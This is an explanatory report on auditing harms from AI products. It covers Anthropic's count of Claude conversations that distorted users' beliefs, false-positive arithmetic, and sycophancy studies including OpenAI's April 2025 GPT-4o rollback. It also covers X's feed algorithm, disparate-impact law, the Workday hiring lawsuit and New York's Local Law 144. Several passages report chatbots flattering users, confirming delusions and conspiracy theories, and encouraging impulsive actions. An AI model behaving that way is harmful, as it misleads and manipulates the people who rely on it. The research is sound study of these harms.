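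A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these distortions, from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected might be mild, and confirming a delusion might be severe. They counted a distortion as *actualised* only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

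A cheap model first discarded about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the other 110,233:

| | Share of all conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% | 270 |

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.048% would mean 48,000 conversations a day. In the group summaries, some users adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Other users sent a partner or relative what Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

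The overall rates hide large differences between topics, much as pooling jobs hid gaps at pymetrics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, and so did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users gave much lower ratings to conversations that had led them to act against their values. A company that relied on ratings would therefore notice the messages users regretted sending but miss the false beliefs. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have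 rated a different answer.

To check the ratings, one person read 50 conversations and scored each on seven scales. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%, though that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. The cheap model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

The researchers had much less evidence for the 0.048% figure. They adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real cases. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger set for those cases. That is partly right, because wrong flags can't exceed 0.048% of conversations if that is all the model flagged. But when a harm is this rare, a tiny false positive rate can account for most of the flags.

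### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. The classifier is rarely wrong about a given conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. A company that reported the share of conversations flagged, 1.09%, as the share that are harmful would overstate the harm about elevenfold.

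An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of true cases caught − false positive rate)

The estimated rate of harm here is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the false positive rate is really 0.9%, the same share of flags implies a true rate of 0.21%, more than twice as high. To measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to read about 38,000 harmless conversations.

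Anthropic's classifier flagged far fewer conversations, so its false positive rate must be far lower than 1%. But if it wrongly flagged just 0.024% of harmless conversations, half of its roughly 720 flags for distorted beliefs would be mistakes. A test on 1,000 harmless conversations would probably miss the problem because it would produce no wrong flags. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because people often don't realise they have been misled or don't return to say so. Wrong flags make the rates too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

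The most efficient check is to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. Reading 100 of the 720 would give the share of correct flags to within about ten percentage points. However, people would have to read some of the most personal conversations in the data, which the system exists to avoid. The company could ask those users for permission, but the ones who agree might differ from the rest.

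Another option is to run a second classifier on everything the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 89% of the conversations flagged by both in the example will be harmful, and the two together will still catch 81% of the harmful conversations. But two similar models might make the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist's dialogue for a real delusion, and then the second adds little.

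### Too much agreement

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*. It is hard to identify in one answer about a personal problem, because telling someone that they acted reasonably may be good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed people's actions. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed them 47% more often than the humans did. Readers of a Reddit forum had voted that the writers of another 2,000 posts were in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

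In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version came away about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. The experiment measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised.

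If a question has a correct answer, auditors can measure sycophancy with matched inputs. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes asking each question twice, once with a mistaken belief from the user and once without. Ignorance leads to mistakes in both versions, so a mistake that appears only when the user has stated the belief reflects agreement with the user.

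On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, having missed that the update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

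Automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. User ratings couldn't have revealed that it was sycophantic, because people tend to like being agreed with. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The problem was clear within two days of the full release, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics are good.

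Chatbots' agreement may also keep people talking. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusion. This is only a correlation, and people already absorbed in a delusion may both draw more endorsement from the chatbot and talk for longer.

### Answers that sound alike

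A chatbot can also give each user a good answer that is much the same as everyone else's. If millions of people use it for ideas, their writing and thinking could become more uniform. This resembles algorithmic monoculture in hiring, although no one is rejected.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the answers for similarity in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

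These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers normally are. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two descriptions of the same phone case will share many words whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

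The original paper's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of 750 answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver, alongside many rarer images. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, so users may be able to reduce the sameness without waiting for companies to retrain their models.

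Neither study collected answers from people, so we can't tell whether the models repeat themselves more than a crowd of human writers would. The studies also didn't measure whether users' own ideas became more alike.

### What X's feed promotes

Feeds are easier to study from outside than chatbots, because each user can record what the platform shows them. X has a "Following" feed of posts from accounts the user chose and a "For You" feed that an algorithm ranks, so researchers can compare the two.

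For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 US users in September and October 2024 to install a browser extension that recorded both of their X feeds. Participants also said how important they found 19 values, such as tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, and the researchers used the labels to estimate how strongly the algorithm promoted each value. They then correlated that ranking with each participant's own. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings are in opposite order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

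Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the posts the algorithm promoted, it was −0.15. The results differed by party and by how people responded to posts:

| Correlation with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted, in a repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
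| Posts people liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts people reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

These correlations are weak, and for Republicans, what the algorithm favored was almost unrelated to their own preferences. The gap between the parties is more reliable, since it appeared in both studies.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain it. Code that the company published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may teach the algorithm to show them more such posts. The evidence for this is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of responses. If that percentage also applies to the researchers' 961 labelled responses, which came from 149 people, the explanation rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

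Some coverage was less careful. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, opens by presenting the explanation as established, although he later quotes Epstein calling the study observational. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. But in the study, likes and reposts were far more common than replies, and they went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

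*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports another audit, which used 1,120 automated accounts to simulate users on X during the 2024 US election. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, and polarising posts 32% more common. Right-leaning posts were also more common in the For You feed for every type of account, which suggests that the algorithm favoured them generally instead of matching them to users who wanted them.

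In an earlier study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users gave their opinions of the posts they saw. They only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological one, and were less likely to prefer its political posts. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Asking users helped to expose this problem, though users' ratings of sycophantic chatbots hid it.

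### What people would otherwise have done

A count of harmful posts or conversations doesn't show how much harm the product caused, because the same people might have come to believe or do the same things without it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared users with and without the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

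Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who were moved to the algorithmic feed later said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who were not moved. Negative views of Ukraine's president were also more common in the group that was moved, at 41% compared with 33%. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, the algorithm shifted opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. It did not significantly change which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

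Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. In an earlier experiment during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta tested only the move off the algorithm, on Facebook and Instagram, and found no effect on political attitudes. A study that tests the change in only one direction can therefore miss an effect.

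The disempowerment study has no such comparison. Someone who adopted a conspiracy theory while talking to Claude might have found it on a forum instead, and someone who asked Claude whether to leave a partner might have asked a friend who always took their side. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one, but they had no comparison group that talked to a friend or got no advice.

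A chatbot company could run a better test by giving a random group of users a less agreeable version and asking everyone, weeks later, how their decisions had turned out. OpenAI compared versions before its April 2025 update but measured whether people liked the answers, so the comparison made a harmful change look like an improvement.

### Who chooses the questions

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's help, but only the company that runs a chatbot has its full logs. Anthropic's researchers could choose which harms to define, which week to sample and which customers to include. They published their scales and instructions, so another company could run the same count on its own chatbot, but outsiders can't repeat it on Claude without the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say companies also have a commercial reason to keep such data private, since it could reveal information about their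 users to competitors.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that reflect badly on its own product. Readers still can't know which other harms it has counted but not publicly reported, or never looked for.

Outside researchers could write the scale and have the company run it on its logs and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who tested its welfare model. Because these harms are so rare, most of the flagged conversations might be false alarms, so the researchers would also need to read some of them, with the users' consent.

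## Deciding whether a measured pattern is a harm

Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't confirm a user's delusions, so an analyst who counts how often it does has measured a harm. A gap in selection rates between groups needs a further judgement. A delivery company that hires only people with a driving licence will turn away a larger share of applicants from any group in which fewer people have one, and few would call that wrong. Someone has to decide whether the benefits of the practice behind the gap outweigh the disadvantage to the people it excludes.

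US law has a procedure for deciding whether a pattern is a harm, the doctrine of *disparate impact*. Under it, an employer can be liable for a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended that. As SHRM recounts, the doctrine began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they predicted good work.

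Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the questions that courts generally ask:

1. *Is there a substantial gap?* The person suing must show that the practice leads to systematically different results for different groups.
2. *Does the practice serve a legitimate need?* The employer must show that it relates to an important business goal.
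3. *Would a less discriminatory alternative serve that need too?* The person suing must show that the employer could have met the same goal with a smaller gap and without undue hardship.

An employer that can't show a need loses. If it can, the person suing loses unless they prove that an alternative exists.

### The three questions applied to one tool

Suppose a call-centre company lets a model choose whom to hire for 680 jobs. The model predicts which applicants will stay at least a year, partly from how long each has spent out of work. It picks 400 of the 1,000 men and 280 of the 1,000 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.70 and z is about 5.7, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Because the model makes the whole decision, the applicants can also show that it caused the gap.

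The company replies that replacing staff is expensive. Before it had the model, it hired by lottery from applicants who met the basic requirements, and 65% of those hires stayed a year, compared with 80% of the people the model picks. A court would probably accept this as a legitimate need. The company would have a weaker case if it could show only that the model picks people who resemble its current staff.

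The applicants' expert then retrains the model without the information about time out of work. The old lottery makes it possible to test both versions, because the company hired people whom either model would have rejected and recorded how long they stayed:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | Stay at least a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Retrained model | 350 | 330 | 0.94 | 79% |
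| Lottery | 340 | 340 | 1.00 | 65% |

With the retrained model, 50 more women get jobs, and about seven more of the 680 recruits leave within a year. This is strong evidence that the company could have met its need with a much smaller gap. The lottery would close the gap, but about 100 more recruits would leave early, too many for it to count as serving the same need. If the lottery had been the only alternative, the company could probably have kept its model despite the impact ratio of 0.70.

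The measurements don't determine how much worse an alternative can perform and still be acceptable. If 76% of the retrained model's recruits had stayed, lawyers could have argued for or against accepting that model as an alternative.

### Searching for an alternative

Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while disagreeing about individual people, so there is often an alternative model with a smaller gap between groups. Auditors look for one by changing the developers' choices, such as the inputs, the label or the weight of each training record. After each change, they retrain the model and measure how well it predicts and how large the gap is. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they changed the label from health care cost to illness.

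An auditor can plot each model's gap against its prediction error. A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if every model with a smaller gap predicts worse. If the disputed model is on the frontier, the company can narrow the gap only by accepting worse predictions. If it is far from the frontier, the company could use another model that has a smaller gap and predicts at least as well. An auditor who tries hundreds of models on the same records will find some that look fairer by luck, so the best one needs another test on new records.

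People who sue a company can rarely afford such a search. Cen and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that uses large models to assess written applications and video interviews. Training a comparable model would take more computing power and data than most applicants could get, and the company might persuade a judge that its model and training data are trade secrets. The paper therefore proposes estimating the frontier from much smaller models:

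1. The applicants obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data it learned from.
2. They train as few as seven small models that strike different balances between accuracy and the gap.
3. They fit a formula to the results.
4. They use the formula to estimate the frontier for a model as large as the disputed one, and see how far that model is from it.

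The formula measures the gap as a difference in selection rates. It measures prediction error with a standard score called *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average, over everyone in the test data, of:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

For a recruit given an 80% chance of staying, the model's loss is 0.22 if she stayed and 1.61 if she left, since it had given leaving only a 20% chance.

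For each size of gap, the formula gives an upper limit on the lowest loss a model could achieve. If the disputed model's loss is above that limit, a better model exists, provided the paper's assumptions hold. A model whose loss is below the limit may also have better alternatives, but this method can't establish that.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data, and it still worked when they broke some of its assumptions. Real applicants' records could break the assumptions in other ways, though. A judge might also want to see an actual alternative instead of a curve. The companies face none of these obstacles, since they have the model and the data.

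### When the same person is rejected everywhere

Disparate-impact law compares groups, so it doesn't help someone whom every employer rejects for a reason unrelated to race, sex or age. Suppose a widely used hiring model has learned from a quirk in its training data to mark down anyone who once worked for a certain bankrupt retailer. Those people may be spread evenly across races, sexes and ages, in which case comparing groups would show no disparity. A philosopher and a law professor have argued that such a pattern can still be wrong, even if no single rejection was.

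They start with one employer acting alone, and call a decision *arbitrary* if it follows a rule that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer that marks down the retailer's former staff will miss good recruits, but applicants have no right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. An isolated arbitrary rejection therefore wrongs no one, unless the employer broke a promise about how it would choose or acted on a bad reason such as race. This argument is convincing for one firm among hundreds, but much less so for a welfare agency, which acts on the public's behalf and arguably owes people a good reason for investigating them.

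The next step in the argument is the factual claim that software spreads the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector. This can happen without a monopoly, because rival vendors' models may learn the same quirks from similar training data. The pymetrics records partly support the claim, since systemic rejection was more common than the independence baseline predicted. But every applicant in the researchers' simulation got a recommendation from at least a tenth of the models, so no one was shut out completely, even though the models all came from one vendor.

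The central moral premise is that shutting someone out of much of an important field, such as work or credit, needs a justification because it severely limits the life they can lead. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs challenges this, since someone else gets each job the rejected person loses. But how the losses are spread also matters. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year for ten years. A shared rule could keep the same ten people out of work for the whole decade, whereas a yearly lottery would leave each of the 100 jobless for one year on average. Total unemployment is the same, but ten years without work probably does one person more damage than one year does to each of ten people.

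Finally, an arbitrary rule can't justify the exclusion, because it doesn't help the employers who use it. A rule that predicts well offers some justification, though perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe. It remains unclear who is at fault, because if every employer was entitled to reject the applicant, none of them in particular owes him a job. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to change the system than to complain about any one employer.

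Two scholars propose choosing a model at random for each decision from several that perform about equally well. Suppose there are ten such models, and each wrongly rejects a different tenth of the qualified applicants. If five employers all use the same model, all five reject the same tenth of qualified applicants. If each employer instead picks one of the ten models at random for each applicant, all five reject only about one qualified applicant in 100,000, although each employer makes as many mistakes as before. Real models tend to share mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

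### Whether "biased" assumes too much

People who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about what justice requires. The philosophy paper *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in education, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it adds to an inequality caused by injustice.

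The paper argues that calling an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a campaign amounts to demanding that someone change it, and that such a demand is authoritarian if people could reasonably reject it. It counts a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist even when both sides had equally good evidence, reasoned flawlessly and had adequate moral motives. It contends that the usual definitions of bias fail even by this standard, because they assume that justice requires some kind of equality and that anyone who contributes to an unjust outcome acts wrongly. Its own definition covers only algorithms whose use would wrongfully cause or worsen unjust inequalities on grounds that nobody could reasonably dispute.

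The bank example shows that a gap in approval rates isn't enough to establish whether the bank is biased, and an auditor can defend a report of the gap more easily than a claim of bias. But when reasonable people disagree, the paper's rule is to adopt the least demanding view, which here lets the bank keep its policy. The rejected borrowers then have to live with a policy that they too could reasonably reject.

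Disparate-impact law also demands less than the definitions the paper criticises. It requires the bank to switch models if another would predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap, but not to compensate for discrimination in schools. Someone who rejects equality as a goal might accept that, because switching would cost the bank little. The requirement still makes sense only if a smaller gap is worth something, which is also open to dispute.

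### Statistics as proof in court

US courts have accepted counts of decisions as evidence of discrimination, even when the alleged discrimination was deliberate. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a trucking company with 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The Supreme Court accepted these figures, together with evidence of more than 40 individual incidents, as proof that the company regularly discriminated. It then required the company to show a lawful reason for rejecting each applicant. This requirement partly solves the problem that a count can't identify which individuals were discriminated against.

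In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, the result depended on the comparison group. Over two years, a school district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black:

| Area used for comparison | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall, compared with what luck typically produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 times |
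| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 times |

The district wanted to leave out the city because the city's schools were making a special effort to recruit Black teachers. Without the city, the shortfall could have been due to chance. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which area to use.

Ten years later the Court refused to accept a pattern as proof in an individual case. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After controlling for dozens of other factors, it found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey five to four, because he had not proved that anyone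 in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority distinguished juries from employers because a different jury decides each murder case, while an employer is responsible for all its decisions over time.

By that reasoning, a screening model is more like the trucking company than Georgia's juries, because the same program makes every decision. But a count of its decisions doesn't show what its developers intended. Cen and colleagues note that lawyers usually rely on disparate impact in cases about automated decisions, because intent is hard to attribute to an algorithm. Changes to disparate impact doctrine therefore matter a great deal for AI.

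### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". His stated reason was that such liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. He told agencies to make enforcement a low priority and to review their pending cases, including those on lending and housing. He also withdrew presidential approval from parts of the Justice Department's rules against discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

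The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the decision and noted that employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased. The commission also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. At that time it was only planning to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, but it approved a final rule in December, according to SHRM.

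The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel went beyond the guidelines and proposed a stricter version of all three questions. The National Law Review reports that people suing would have to prove that a specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that was equally effective for the employer, including in cost and ease of administration. An employer would need to show only that its practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, according to *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), by the employers' association CWC. In the call-centre example, the retrained model might then fail as an alternative, because 79% of its recruits stayed instead of 80%.

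CWC also quotes the opinion's description of disparate impact as a tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination". On this reading, a wide gap would matter mainly as evidence that someone intended it. A model trained on old records can produce a gap that nobody intended or knew about, so this reading could leave many of the patterns in AI products outside the law.

The opinion left private and state-law claims in place, but Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect opponents of disparate impact to use the department's arguments in court. In his order, Trump also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides the state laws. Because the EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact claims, enforcement at the federal level depends largely on private lawsuits.

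### The Workday litigation

The lawsuit against Workday is an important test of how disparate impact applies to an AI vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that he says used Workday's tools. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. His lawyers argue that his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race.

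A hundred rejections are weak evidence of discrimination on their own, so the plaintiffs need to compare groups. They cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance were 3%, about one in 20 would.

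Judge Rita Lin has mostly allowed the case to proceed:

- Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' employer. Lin accepted that it could be liable as its clients' agent, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact.
- In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim. She reasoned that whether Workday's system disadvantages older people is a single question for all of them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.
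- In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, as HR Dive (2026) reports.
- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

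Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology assesses only job qualifications. That doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies, because an unbroken work history can look like a qualification, and screening for it can exclude people who have been ill.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected using Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion. When Workday objected that the age claim might cover hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave them uninformed.

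More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. Workday also says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. If so, the plaintiffs may need a separate count for each feature.

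Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. Graduation dates might be used to estimate it. Lin's 2025 order cites an earlier case against Google in which the court told both sides to discuss using graduation dates to identify older applicants.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will tend to report rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants in each group. If the gap was wider where the features were on, and the employers and jobs were otherwise similar, the software would be a likely cause.

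Judge Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software puts any group at a disadvantage.

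## Audits and disclosure required by law

Nearly four years after Derek Mobley sued Workday, his lawyers still lack the records of applicants' ages they need to compare older and younger people. A law can require companies to count their decisions and publish the results before anyone sues. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to examine the results.

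### What New York requires and what it leaves out

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people and plays a large part in deciding who advances. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and the rules that followed, an employer that uses such a tool has three main duties:

- It must make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
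- It must publish a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, although it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. The summary must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown.

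Some tools only produce scores, and each employer picks its own cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, regardless of the employer's cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio will be 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 0.54, which the published audit doesn't include.

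According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to take any specific action if an audit suggests disparate impact, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That figure is unreliable because the sample includes only 12 Asian women, but Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the tool even if the sample had included thousands.

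Auditors may also pool records from many employers that use the same tool, even if the employers hire for different kinds of job. Pooling jobs hid the adverse impact at pymetrics, and pooling employers can hide it too. Suppose an auditor has records of 10,000 men and 10,000 women from many employers, and the tool selected 5,000 of the men and 4,750 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.95. One employer contributed 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selected 50 of its men and 25 of its women, a ratio of 0.50. That employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on the same audit without contributing any records.

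The city keeps no public register of audits, so anyone who wants to read them has to search employers' websites. The required calculations cover only race and sex, so an audit that met every requirement would not have tested the age claims against Workday.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Hiring software is common, but the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule a conclusion that the employer reached on other grounds.

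Suppose two employers use the same software to choose whom to interview. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and experience and education 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other factor. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes this as a loophole, because employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

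When outsiders find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer broke the law, an uncertainty the researchers call *null compliance*. The employer may have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find. It may also never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and decided to hide the result. The students' search can't establish how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered only the 18 that published audits, every covered employer in the sample had published one, but if it covered all 391, 95% had not.

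Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study, says the researchers suspected employers of publishing favourable audits and withholding bad ones, because a low ratio could attract lawsuits. The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, which reduces the risk from federal regulators, but private plaintiffs can still use a published ratio as evidence.

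### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits until November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work and collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named one, one type of job. The researchers found reports for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry study found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover some of that software.

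In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased.

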